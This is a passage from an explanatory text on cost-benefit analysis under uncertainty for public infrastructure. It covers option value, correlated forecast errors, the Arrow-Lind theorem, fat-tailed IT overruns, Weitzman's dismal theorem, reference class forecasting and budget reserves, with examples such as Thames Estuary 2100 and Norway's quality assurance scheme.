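According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for raising the upstream defences moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a barrier option from 2050 to 2040, to allow more time for planning and approval. The 2012 plan had favoured two of the options. In the review, the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, so the agency kept every one open. If it had committed to one of its two favourites in 2012, it would have relied on a ranking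 that its later figures did not clearly support.

The plan's estimated cost also rose by about 50%, to £16.2 billion for 2023 to 2100. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* attributes the increase partly to inflation and partly to the faster deterioration.

In August 2026 the agency published a summary of its 15-year review. That month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it was closing more often than they had expected. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion, more than the agency's estimate for the entire plan. The agency has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

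If those figures are right, a decision in 2040 would be too late. With a 30-year building time, a barrier needed by 2060 must be started by 2030, and one needed by 2050 should have been started by 2020. Regular reviews revealed the problem decades before the existing barrier reaches its limit, which a fixed plan might not have done. But the time left to learn before deciding depends on how long the work takes as well as how fast the sea rises, and the estimates of both have increased since 2012.

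### When waiting is the wrong choice

The bridge example assumed that delay only postpones the benefits. If the existing crossing is so bad that the new bridge would bring an extra £20 million in benefits in its first year, the county would permanently lose that extra benefit by waiting. The loss exceeds the £17.3 million gain from waiting, so the county should build now.

The threshold formula reflects the same trade-off. McDonald and Siegel find that with a discount rate and variance of 2% each, benefits must be twice the cost to justify investing now if the project's value is steady on average, but only about 1.2 times the cost if the value is falling by 5% a year, and 1.04 times if it is falling by 25%. The opportunity may also disappear if, for instance, someone else builds on the site. In their model, a yearly chance of this has the same effect as raising the discount rate by that amount.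 With 20% volatility and a 4% discount rate, a 4% yearly chance of losing the opportunity lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.64.

Waiting is also useless if the county learns nothing, as the OECD notes in discussing quasi-option value. Partial information may not justify waiting either. Suppose that next year the county gets a consultant's prediction instead of the carmaker's announcement. If the prediction is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth £18.2 million. If it is right 60% of the time, waiting is worth £9.1 million, less than the £10 million from building now. The prediction has to be right at least 62% of the time to justify the delay, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

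The risk of irreversible damage can favour acting early over waiting. Suppose a wetland will dry out this year unless the county spends £10 million on pumps now, and saving it permanently will cost another £50 million next year. The wetland is worth £100 million if a rare bird breeds there and nothing if it doesn't. The two possibilities are equally likely, and a survey will show which is true within a year. Committing to the whole scheme today has an expected net benefit of −£10 million, so it fails the usual test. But if the county runs the pumps for a year and finishes the scheme only if the survey finds the bird, the expected net benefit is +£12.7 million. The pumps are worth buying because they keep the wetland from drying out before the county has the survey results.

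With many environmental policies, a government that cuts pollution may spend money it can't recover on equipment, and a government that waits may allow damage it can't repair. Option value is then a reason both to wait and to act. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the two losses and how soon better information will arrive.

The 1974 results are also most reliable for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a dam. When the choice is how much to do, such as how much to pollute this year, expecting to learn more later does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised. But it fails when people are very unwilling to accept lower consumption in some years in exchange for higher consumption in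 others. Such people find it hard to hold back today, even if doing so would leave them more choices once they know more.

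## When errors do not average out: shared errors, risk and extreme outcomes

A county deciding on one bridge can protect itself against forecast errors by delaying or staging the project. Governments that build hundreds of projects have a simpler defence, because unbiased errors cancel if they are independent. In the earlier example of a hundred flood barriers, whose outcomes were assumed to be independent, about sixty lost money and the programme still gained around £200 million.

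### Errors that projects share

Suppose a programme has $n$ projects of equal size. Each forecast error has variance $v$, and the errors of any two projects have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{nv + n(n-1)rv}{n^2} = v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

As the programme grows, the second term in the bracket approaches zero, but the first stays at $r$. The table shows the standard deviation of the average error when each project's error has a standard deviation of 40%.

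| Number of projects | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 25 | 8% | 15% | 23% |
| 100 | 4% | 13% | 22% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 13% | 22% |

With 25 projects, a correlation of 0.3 between their forecast errors makes the average error almost three times as spread out as it would be if the errors were independent, and adding more projects hardly reduces the spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the whole programme costs at least 20% more than forecast is 0.6% with independent errors and 19% with a correlation of 0.3.

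Forecast errors are correlated when the forecasts share a source. For every road, planners often use the same economic growth forecast, the same flawed traffic model, and the same price index for steel and wages. When Danish forecasters assumed that the fall in traffic during the oil crises would last, the average error across their roads reached 55%, and adding more roads to the programme would not have reduced it.

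An agency can estimate the correlation between its forecast errors from its own records. If it finishes 25 projects a year with errors of 40%, the average error should vary by about 8 percentage points from year to year when the errors are independent. If the average varies by 20 points instead, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.22.

### Spreading risk over taxpayers

When errors don't cancel across projects, a government can still spread the losses over many people. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed that, under certain conditions, spreading losses this way lets the government ignore risk and judge projects by expected net benefit alone.

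Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining £60 million or losing £40 million, so its expected net benefit is £10 million and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is £50 million. Each of $n$ taxpayers has an income $y$ of £30,000 and takes an equal share. The amount each would pay to avoid the risk is roughly

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{(\sigma/n)^2}{y}$$

where $\eta$ is relative risk aversion, the percentage by which an extra pound loses value to someone whose income rises by 1%. The OECD cites an estimate of about 1.5 from British insurance markets. With 10,000 taxpayers, the risk costs each of them £625, or £6.25 million in total, which is more than half of the expected gain. With a million taxpayers, it costs each of them 6p and £62,500 in total. Gallagher and Snow point out that the fall in the total matters more than the fall in each person's share. The total falls because doubling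 the number of taxpayers cuts each person's cost to a quarter.

*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) lists the conditions for the theorem to hold. The government must collect all the benefits, pay all the costs and pass the net result on through taxes. Each person's share must shrink towards zero as the population grows. The project's returns must also be independent of people's incomes.

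Foldes and Rees doubt that many projects meet the theorem's conditions. If a flood barrier protects a whole city, each resident gets the full protection. An electricity grid has to grow with the population, so each person's share stays the same size. An irrigation scheme may benefit only a few hundred farmers, and the theorem does not apply to their risk unless the government taxes away their gains and compensates their losses.

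Taxes can also break the independence condition. Suppose a government uses a project's profits to cut income tax. A person then gains more from the project in years when she earns more relative to others, even if the project's profits do not vary with her income. Foldes and Rees conclude that, apart from some implausible special cases, the theorem requires the project's income to be free of tax and the government to keep none of it for public spending. They add that taxes may instead make a person's gain fall as her income rises, in which case ignoring the correlation would undervalue the project.

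### Projects that do badly in a recession

If a project's returns follow the national economy, spreading the risk over more people doesn't remove it. Suppose the project above gains £60 million in a boom, when incomes are £31,500, and loses £40 million in a slump, when they are £28,500. The losses arrive when people can least afford them, which adds a cost of

$$\eta\,\frac{\text{Cov}(y, B)}{y} = 1.5 \times \frac{1{,}500 \times 50\text{ million}}{30{,}000} = £3.75\text{ million}$$

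where $B$ is the project's net benefit. Doubling the number of taxpayers halves each person's cost but doubles the number of people who bear it, so the total remains £3.75 million. After this deduction, the project is worth about £6.2 million, not £10 million.

According to the OECD, Britain's *Green Book* leaves out this cost because most projects are small compared with the economy. That is a weak reason, since halving a project's size halves both the cost and the expected gain, so the cost takes the same share of the project's value.

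Baumstark and Gollier (2014), in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, accept the theorem for projects whose benefits are independent of the economy, but see no reason to expect this in general. Asplund (2020), in *Discount rates and public infrastructure investments*, reports Swedish estimates by Hultkrantz and others that the value of travel time savings largely follows national income. Transport investments in Sweden have therefore been almost as risky as a well-diversified portfolio of shares. Asplund uses this to argue against building because interest rates are low. A government can borrow cheaply because its lenders bear little risk, but the public still bears the project's risk.

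She used two methods to estimate a discount rate that allows for this risk. One, based on how people value consumption over time, gave 2.5% a year, and the other, based on the returns the money could earn elsewhere, gave about 7%. A benefit of £100 in thirty years is worth £48 today at the lower rate and £13 at the higher one. The Swedish data are good evidence that the risk exists, but because these estimates differ so much, it remains unclear how much to deduct for it.

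Lapeyre and Quinet (2017), in *A simple GDP-based model for public investments at risk*, observe that economists have mostly dealt with economy-wide risk by changing the discount rate, and have not derived a decision rule for public investment from it. Raising the rate is a crude correction because it reduces the weight of a project's late benefits, as intended, but also of its late costs, such as dismantling a nuclear power station. A project with uncertain costs at the end of its life can therefore look better after an adjustment for risk.

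A project that does well in bad times is worth more than its average return. The OECD describes a farmer who can buy flood defences that gain him £350 in a flood year and cost him £100 in any other year. A flood has a 20% chance, so he loses £10 a year on average. But the gain comes when the flood has cut his income from £5,000 to £4,000. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the OECD values the defences at about +£7.

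### Certainty equivalents

A cost-benefit analysis can account for risk aversion by replacing an uncertain amount with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that people would value just as highly. In an OECD example, households can each consume 100 in a normal year but only 10 after a flood, which has a 20% chance of happening. Expected consumption is 82. With a risk aversion of 1.2, the value of consuming $c$ is proportional to $-c^{-0.2}$.

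1. Average $c^{-0.2}$ over the two outcomes: 0.2 × 0.631 + 0.8 × 0.398 = 0.445.
2. Find the guaranteed consumption that gives the same figure: $0.445^{-5}$, or 57.5 before rounding.

A household would therefore give up 42.5 to be sure of consuming 100. Of this, 18 is the expected damage and 24.5 is the premium for avoiding the risk. A flood barrier that costs 30 per household fails a test based on expected damage but passes one based on certainty equivalents.

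Eliminating the flood risk is worth 37 to a household with a risk aversion of 1 and 64 to one with a risk aversion of 2. The value also depends on whether somebody else already bears the loss. If a national scheme fully compensated flooded households, and floods hit different towns in different years, the scheme would cost about 18 per household and the barrier would be worth little more than that.

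### Overruns against a fixed budget

Under a fixed budget, unbiased cost errors can reduce average benefits even if nobody dislikes risk. Suppose an agency has £60 million and four possible projects, each forecast to cost £20 million. Their benefits are £60, £50, £40 and £30 million, and the agency plans to build the best three. If the first two together cost £20 million more than forecast, it can't afford the third and loses £40 million of benefits. If they cost £20 million less, it can also build the fourth and gains £30 million. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average cost error is zero, but the agency loses £5 million of benefits on average.

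The loss arises because an agency that ranks its projects well always cuts something better than what it would add. The loss is larger if the overrun appears after all three projects have started, since the agency may then have to leave one half-built. If errors were independent across a large programme, the total would be close to the budget and the agency would have little to cut. Shared errors make large cuts much more likely, which is one reason agencies budget for more than the expected cost.

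### Averages that depend on rare disasters

The calculations so far assume that errors have a stable average and standard deviation, which an agency can learn from its records. Suppose that 99 in 100 IT projects cost exactly what their sponsors forecast, and that one in 100 costs 50 times its forecast. The true average cost is then 1.49 times the forecast. An agency with 25 completed projects has a 78% chance of having had no such overrun, in which case it finds an average ratio of cost to forecast of 1 and concludes that its forecasts are unbiased. With one overrun the average is already 2.96, so no sample of 25 can give an average close to the true one.

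Real IT projects show a similar pattern. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects from companies and US federal agencies. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, and the median project cost exactly its estimate. But projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The worst cost 280 times its estimate, 33 standard deviations above the average, which would be practically impossible if the ratios followed a bell curve.

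That project had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, so it did little financial harm. But when Flyvbjerg and colleagues split the sample into three groups by size, each group, including the largest projects, had a similar tail of extreme overruns. The most expensive project cost $8.7 billion, about 15% of the sample's total spending.

The extreme overruns fit a power law, a curve whose tail falls much more slowly than a bell curve's. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the probability density of a cost ratio $x$ is proportional to $x^{-2.3}$. The chance of exceeding a given ratio is then

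$$P(X > x \mid X > 2) = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}$$

One in twenty of these projects costs more than 20 times its estimate, and one in 400 costs more than 200 times its estimate. The curve implies that they cost 8.7 times their estimates on average. These 495 projects are enough to account for nearly all of the sample's average overrun, so the other nine-tenths of the sample must have cost close to their estimates.

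A curve with this exponent has a finite average but no finite variance, so there is no $v$ to put into the formula for the average error. Averaging still works, but very slowly. To halve the error in its average, an agency needs about twenty times as many projects, rather than the four times it would need if the variance were finite. The typical worst overrun also grows about sixfold with each tenfold increase in the number of projects.

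Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and say that the average cost overrun of IT projects does not exist, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they fitted the curve only to projects above a cut-off of between 7 and 19 times the estimate, the exponent fell below 2, which would mean an infinite average. Whether the average is finite depends on the far end of the tail, where there are few projects. Their best overall fit has an exponent of 2.3, which gives a finite average. The data may understate the risk in other respects, because only 29 of the 367 firms they approached took part and the sample leaves out cancelled projects.

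One proposed explanation for extreme overruns is that faults spread between connected parts of a system. A simulation of this process covered 5,000 projects, each with 300 components. About half the components were unconnected, and one was linked to 75 others. A random component went over budget, and the overrun spread at full strength to every component linked to it. The totals followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The simulation shows that spreading faults could produce this pattern, but the initial overruns were as large as 280 times a component's cost, so very large overruns were present before any spreading took place.

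Analysts usually trim outliers, which makes the problem worse. The British government's average overrun for IT projects, for instance, leaves out the most extreme 5% at each end. This gives a more stable figure but removes the projects that cause most of the average overrun.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Unlike a very bad IT project, which can bankrupt a company, a very bad outcome for the climate could affect everybody's consumption at once. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that cost-benefit analysis can break down in such cases.

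Let $C$ be consumption in about two centuries as a multiple of today's, and let $Y$ be its logarithm. An extra unit of consumption is worth $C^{-\eta}$ to people at that time, so the value today of a guaranteed extra unit, leaving aside discounting for time, is

$$E\left[C^{-\eta}\right] = E\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right]$$

If $Y$ follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the average of $e^{-\eta Y}$ is finite. But economists have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls only as a power of $Y$. As $Y$ becomes more negative, $e^{-\eta Y}$ grows exponentially, faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite. More observations thin the tail, but never enough to make the average finite. This result is called the "dismal theorem". Taken literally,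 it implies that people today should give up almost everything to prevent a climate catastrophe.

Weitzman avoided an infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends. He linked this minimum to a number $\lambda$ that measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the chance of that outcome. For an individual's own death, $\lambda$ is about 100, which means a person would give up 1% of their consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. For the end of civilisation, $\lambda$ is presumably much higher. With a risk aversion of 2 and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, people should give up a share $1 - 1/(1 + 0.005\lambda)$ of their consumption to remove the risk.

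| Value of $\lambda$ | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman gives the figure for 1,000. Nobody knows which row is right, and he sees this as the real difficulty. An analyst can always remove the infinity by choosing a limit, but the answer then depends on that limit.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) objects that an extra unit of consumption can't be infinitely valuable, even to someone close to starvation. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming by the end of the century, both with a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. Warming of $T$ degrees cuts consumption to $1/(1+T)$ of its normal level. The table applies his set-up with a risk aversion of 2, and assumes that the value of an extra unit stops rising once warming reaches a certain level. The last two columns give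 the expected value of an extra unit, compared with 1 without warming.

| Warming at which the value stops rising | Consumption lost at that point | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 89% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 50°C | 98% | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Never | 100% | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 8°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies slightly more spending than the fat-tailed one because it makes moderately high temperatures more likely. Pindyck is right that a fat tail alone does not decide the policy. But the last column also supports Weitzman, since the fat-tailed figure more than triples as the limit rises from 10°C to 50°C.

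Antony Millner, an economist at the Grantham Research Institute, found that even if each person's utility is limited, some ways of combining individual preferences into a social judgement still make a catastrophe infinitely bad. He considers that result counterintuitive and proposes a measure of welfare that gives catastrophes less weight.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that Weitzman's dismal theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. In his example, the theorem would require people to pay for a $10 trillion programme that could deflect a killer asteroid, however small the chance of an impact, even one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. He looked at historical collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough to produce an infinite expected loss. That evidence is limited, since history contains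 no collapse of the kind Weitzman had in mind.

Nordhaus's other objection is that the theorem doesn't compare any policies. If no available policy would prevent the worst cases, they don't affect which policy is best, even if their harm is unbounded. Cost-benefit analysis depends on the difference between acting and not acting, which can be finite even when the expected loss is infinite.

Weitzman accepted that the theorem does not apply if people are already confident that the damage is limited, or if the risk affects only a small part of a society's wealth. Most roads, bridges and IT systems meet the second condition, so a government can still use expected values for them, as long as it counts rare disasters.

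Nordhaus suggests repeating the analysis with ever rarer events to see how far into the tail an analyst must look. Suppose a building code bans houses within 100 metres of a fault, based on earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year. If the distance hardly changes when the analysis includes earthquakes with a 0.1% chance, then a 0.01% chance, the tail does not matter much. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best policy.

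By this test, the average from the fitted curve for IT projects converges, but slowly. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the part of the curve up to 20 times the estimate accounts for half of their average cost. The part up to 200 times accounts for three-quarters, and the part up to 2,000 times, which is beyond any project on record, accounts for seven-eighths.

An IT sponsor can also limit its losses, which a government facing climate change may not be able to do. If the sponsor cancels every project that reaches ten times its estimate, the average cost of projects in the tail falls from 8.7 to about 4.6 times the estimate, and no project can exceed the limit. The sponsor loses any benefits the cancelled projects would have brought, so the rule is worthwhile only if those benefits are smaller than the spending it avoids.

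## Building ranges and budgets from the record of past forecasts

An agency can use the record of earlier projects to set a new project's budget and estimate how far its forecasts could miss. In reference class forecasting, the agency collects completed projects that resemble the new one, measures how far their forecasts missed, and assumes that the new forecasts could miss by similar amounts.

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story of a team that Kahneman joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them asked the team's expert how long similar teams had taken. About 40% of those teams had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert thought this team was slightly below average. The team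 carried on and finished eight years later.

Flyvbjerg describes the method in three steps, which work as follows for a road.

1. Choose a reference class of completed roads that resemble the new one.
2. Divide each road's actual traffic (or cost) by its forecast, and put the ratios in order.
3. Multiply the new forecast by those ratios. If 5% of past roads had a ratio below 0.62 and 5% had one above 1.37, a forecast of 30,000 vehicles a day gives a 90% range of about 18,700 to 41,100.

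The ratios reflect everything that went wrong on past projects, including problems nobody had foreseen. Planners may adjust the result if their project is safer or riskier than others in its class. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, warns that such adjustments need hard evidence, because without it forecasts become too optimistic again. Edinburgh's tram project, for instance, had a procurement strategy that was supposed to reduce risk, but according to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), its effect was still untested when planners wrote the final business case.

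### How wide to draw the class

Kahneman and Tversky gave no rule for choosing the reference class beyond using similar cases, as *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) points out. A wide class includes projects unlike the new one, and a narrow class may include too few projects to show the spread.

The table applies the National Academies' records of road traffic to a forecast of 30,000 vehicles a day. The second and third classes group roads by forecast traffic, and 30,000 is the boundary between them.

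| Reference class | Projects | 90% range (vehicles a day) |
|---|---|---|
| All roads | 1,291 | 18,700–41,100 |
| Forecasts of 22,001 to 30,000 | 133 | 17,900–42,500 |
| Forecasts of 30,001 to 40,000 | 115 | 18,100–33,700 |

Either of the two narrower classes is a reasonable choice. The lower ends of their ranges agree, but the upper ends differ by almost 9,000 vehicles. Each upper end depends on the six or seven roads in the class whose traffic exceeded the forecast by the most.

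According to the Muskrat Falls report, 20 to 30 past projects are enough to start with. That may be enough to estimate a typical overrun, but not a rare one. Suppose an agency sets its budgets at a level that 16 of its 20 past projects stayed within. Even if future projects are like the past ones, the share that stays within that level could plausibly be from 60% to 90%. If 80 of 100 past projects had stayed within it, the plausible range would be 72% to 86%.

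Some projects have no usable reference class. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) concludes that reference class forecasting does not apply to a nuclear plant with a radically different design. But Flyvbjerg points out that most projects that are merely new to a particular city use familiar technology, so their planners can learn from projects elsewhere.

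### Fitting a range with quantile regression

An analyst can estimate how the range changes with project characteristics by using all the projects instead of one narrow class. Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues (2021) did this in *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy*, using 3,912 road segments from the same 1,291 projects. Each segment had a forecast and a traffic count from after the project opened.

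Picture each segment as a dot on a chart, with its forecast along the bottom and its actual traffic up the side. Ordinary regression draws a line through the middle of the dots. Quantile regression draws a line with a chosen share of the dots below it. For the 95th percentile, the computer finds the intercept $a$ and slope $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\lvert y_i - a - bF_i\rvert$$

where $F_i$ is the forecast, $y_i$ is the actual traffic, and the weight $w_i$ is 0.95 for dots above the line and 0.05 for dots below it. Raising the line by one vehicle reduces the sum by 0.95 for each dot above and increases it by 0.05 for each dot below. These effects balance when 5% of the dots are above the line. For the 5th percentile, the two weights swap places.

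Hoque (2022), in *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts*, gives the fitted lines.

| Line | Equation | Actual traffic for a forecast of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −827 + 0.624 × forecast | 17,900 |
| Median | 37 + 0.941 × forecast | 28,300 |
| 95th percentile | 2,940 + 1.421 × forecast | 45,600 |

A second version of the model lets the slopes depend on the type of road, the forecasting method, the number of years ahead, and unemployment when the forecast was made. Suppose that in 2019, with unemployment at 4%, planners used a travel model to forecast 30,000 vehicles on an existing arterial road (a main road below motorway standard) five years later. The slope of the 95th percentile line starts at 1.254. The five years add 0.098 and unemployment adds 0.040, while the road type subtracts 0.116 and the travel model subtracts 0.101, which makes the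 slope 1.175. With an intercept of 977, the line gives 36,200 vehicles. The 5th percentile line gives 18,700, so the 90% range is about 19,000 to 36,000.

The table changes this example one feature at a time. The figures come from Hoque's equations.

| Forecast of 30,000 for an existing road | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial, travel model, 5 years ahead | 18,700 | 26,200 | 36,200 |
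| Arterial, travel model, 10 years ahead | 19,600 | 27,400 | 39,200 |
| Arterial, past trend extended, 10 years ahead | 17,500 | 27,600 | 42,200 |
| Local or collector road, past trend extended, 10 years ahead | 15,700 | 25,700 | 36,000 |

(Hoque's text gives 21,000 to 46,000 for the third case, which doesn't match the equations.) In every row the median is below the forecast, so a planner should also lower the central figure.

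The model gives new roads a narrower range than existing ones, which Hoque finds counterintuitive. He speculates that forecasters may take more care with new roads. The model also treats every segment as a separate observation, although segments of the same project tend to have similar errors. One agency supplied a third of the segments but only 8% of the projects, so its habits strongly influence the lines. NCHRP therefore advises agencies to use these equations only until they have enough records to fit their own.

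The results are much less stable for public transport, where there are few records. Hoque fitted similar lines to about 125 American projects. When the forecast was the only input, a forecast of 15,000 passengers a day gave a range of 3,700 to 19,200. When he added project characteristics, the range for a light rail line to the city centre was 1,600 to 26,200. Only about six projects lie beyond each end of such a range, so neither version can estimate the ends precisely.

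### Whether the decision changes inside the range

A wide range matters only if the best decision changes within it. Suppose two lanes are enough for up to 17,000 vehicles a day, four lanes for up to 40,000, and six lanes for more. The arterial road with a range of 18,700 to 36,200 needs four lanes anywhere in its range, so the planners can choose four without another study. If they had used the simple lines for all roads, the range would have reached 45,600, and they might have paid for a study of whether to build six.

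The same road can pass this test for its number of lanes but fail it for its net benefit. Suppose its benefits exceed its costs only if it carries at least 25,000 vehicles a day, which is inside the range and just below the median of 26,200. NCHRP's equations put the 20th percentile for this road at 22,600, so the chance that its benefits won't exceed its costs is between 20% and 50%.

In *Managing Traffic Forecast Uncertainty*, Anam, Miller and Amanin (2020) examined five road studies in Virginia. For each study, they worked out how large the forecast error would have had to be to change the decision, then compared that with the actual error.

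| Study | Error that would change the decision | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 20% |
| 2 | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 64% |
| 4 | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 34% | 52% |

The error was large enough to matter in four of the five studies, which is much less reassuring than NCHRP's finding that 95% of its forecasts were accurate to within half a lane. But five studies are too few to generalise from, and the Virginia forecasts had much larger errors on average than those in NCHRP's sample.

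### P50 and P80 budgets

Planners can also use these records to set a budget. The final cost has a 50% chance of staying within a P50 budget and an 80% chance of staying within a P80 budget. British roads had a median overrun of 16%, and one in five overran by at least 37%. For a road estimated at £100 million, the P50 budget is £116 million and the P80 budget is £137 million. Flyvbjerg reported similar uplifts in 2006 from an earlier class of 172 roads. He recommended adding 15% for an even chance of an overrun and 45% for a one-in-ten chance. For railways, an even chance required adding 40%.

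For British roads, the P50 budget is lower than the expected cost because large overruns pull the average above the median. These roads cost 20% more than forecast on average, so a road forecast at £100 million has an expected cost of £120 million but a P50 budget of £116 million. If an agency gave 25 such roads P50 budgets, about half would finish within budget, but the programme would overspend by £100 million on average. A cost-benefit analysis should therefore use the expected cost.

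The P80 budget suits an agency that must be fairly sure it will not need to ask for more money. It is too high for comparing benefits with costs, because using it would treat £17 million of reserve as certain spending.

### One reserve for many projects

If every project has its own P80 budget, the reserves add up to far more than the programme needs. Suppose the final cost of each of 25 roads follows a bell curve with a mean of £120 million and a standard deviation of £20 million. Each road's P80 budget is then £136.8 million, which includes a reserve of £16.8 million above the expected cost. The 25 reserves total about £420 million.

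If the errors are independent, the total cost has a standard deviation of only £100 million ($20 \times \sqrt{25}$), so a single reserve of £84 million gives the whole programme an 80% chance of staying within budget. Separate reserves for each road would total five times as much, and about five of the 25 roads would still run out while others had money left over.

Pooling saves less when the roads' errors are correlated. If the errors of any two roads have a correlation of 0.3, the pooled reserve must be £241 million, and with perfect correlation it must be the full £420 million. The calculation is also unreliable for IT projects, where one extreme overrun could use up the whole reserve.

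### Norway's quality assurance scheme

A pooled reserve works only if somebody above the individual projects controls it, as in Norway. Since 2000, Norway's Ministry of Finance has required outside consultants to check the cost estimates of the largest public projects before Parliament approves the money. The consultants estimate a probability distribution for the final cost. Parliament normally sets the spending limit at about P85, while the agency that builds the project gets a lower target of about P50. The agency needs permission from a higher authority to spend the difference.

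For a road with the bell curve above, the target would be £120 million and the limit about £141 million, so the agency would not control the £21 million between them. In 2005 the government added a review at an earlier stage of planning, in which consultants assess the choice of concept, such as whether to build a bridge or improve a ferry.

The Norwegian consultants rely largely on an analysis of each project's own costs and risks, whereas Britain's uplifts come from the past record of similar projects. Analyzing the individual project can account for unusual ground or a new design, but it can also produce too narrow a range if the consultants miss a risk or treat related costs as independent.

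### Britain's uplifts for optimism bias

Since 2003, HM Treasury has told departments to adjust their estimates for past errors. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out uplifts for different types of transport project. Reviewers first applied them in 2004 to a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that the result led to a re-evaluation of the line.

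The main evidence on whether the uplifts worked is Park's (2021) study of 107 major projects, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. The average British cost overrun fell from 38% before the reform to 5% afterwards. British projects also beat their target rate of finishing within budget by 12%, while projects in the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell 17% short of theirs.

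The two British groups are not fully comparable. The 38% comes from a Treasury review of large public procurement in general, while the later projects were all in transport. Park could not recheck the older projects because the government no longer held their records.

Even if the fall is real, it shows better budgeting rather than cheaper projects. Suppose projects estimated at £100 million used to cost £138 million. If the government now budgets £131 million and the final cost stays the same, the overrun drops from 38% to 5%. The method is meant to produce realistic budgets, which let a government reject projects that are worth less than they will cost.

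Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where promoters deliberately understate costs, but Kahneman expected it to work there too, as long as an independent body carried out the check. The British improvement in Park's results favours Kahneman's view, because public transport projects attract plenty of political pressure.

### Objections to relying on the record

Park also describes a worry that managers may spend a generous reserve just because it is available. This waste would not show up in overrun figures. If the projects above would have cost £125 million under a tight budget, but managers spent £138 million because the money was available, the overrun would still be 5%. To detect the waste, a government would have to compare unit costs, such as the cost per kilometre, with those of similar projects under tighter budgets. Norway's split between target and limit gives partial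 protection, because project managers cannot spend the reserve without approval.

Promoters who know the uplift can also offset it by submitting lower estimates. If officials add 16% to every road estimate, a promoter who expects a cost of £100 million can submit £86 million and still get a budget of about £100 million. Later records will then show larger overruns against the submitted estimates, so officials will raise the uplift, and promoters will have a reason to submit even lower figures. An estimate made independently of the promoter breaks this cycle.

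The records cover only projects that governments chose to build, and governments are more likely to choose projects whose costs have been underestimated. If a government has already chosen a road in the usual way, the road's cost estimate has been through the same selection, so past overruns are a fair guide to its budget. For a proposal that is still competing for money, past overruns are likely to be too pessimistic a guide. Leaving out abandoned projects has the opposite effect and makes the record too optimistic. If Kahneman's team had looked only at completed curriculum projects, it would have got a range of seven to ten years and missed the 40% chance of never finishing.

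The future may differ from the record. The errors in the NCHRP sample include the effects of the 2008 financial crisis, which few planners would have thought to simulate. But they do not reflect the effects of self-driving vehicles, which Hoque gives as a risk for forecasts that extend to 2040. An agency can reduce this problem by adding new results as projects open. For changes that no past project has experienced, it has to add its own scenarios, and the range from the record is then better read as a minimum.

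## Decision rules that use the whole range

The arterial road with a forecast of 30,000 vehicles a day needed four lanes at every traffic level in its range, but its net benefit could be positive or negative. A county in that position needs a rule for deciding whether to build. One rule is to choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, but this requires a probability for every outcome and can lead the county to approve projects that are quite likely to have a negative net benefit. Several other rules are meant to avoid one or both of these drawbacks.

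### Requiring a minimum chance of success

Suppose a county builds a project only if it has at least an 80% chance of a positive net benefit.

| Project | Possible net benefits (£ million) | Chance of a gain | Expected net benefit (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
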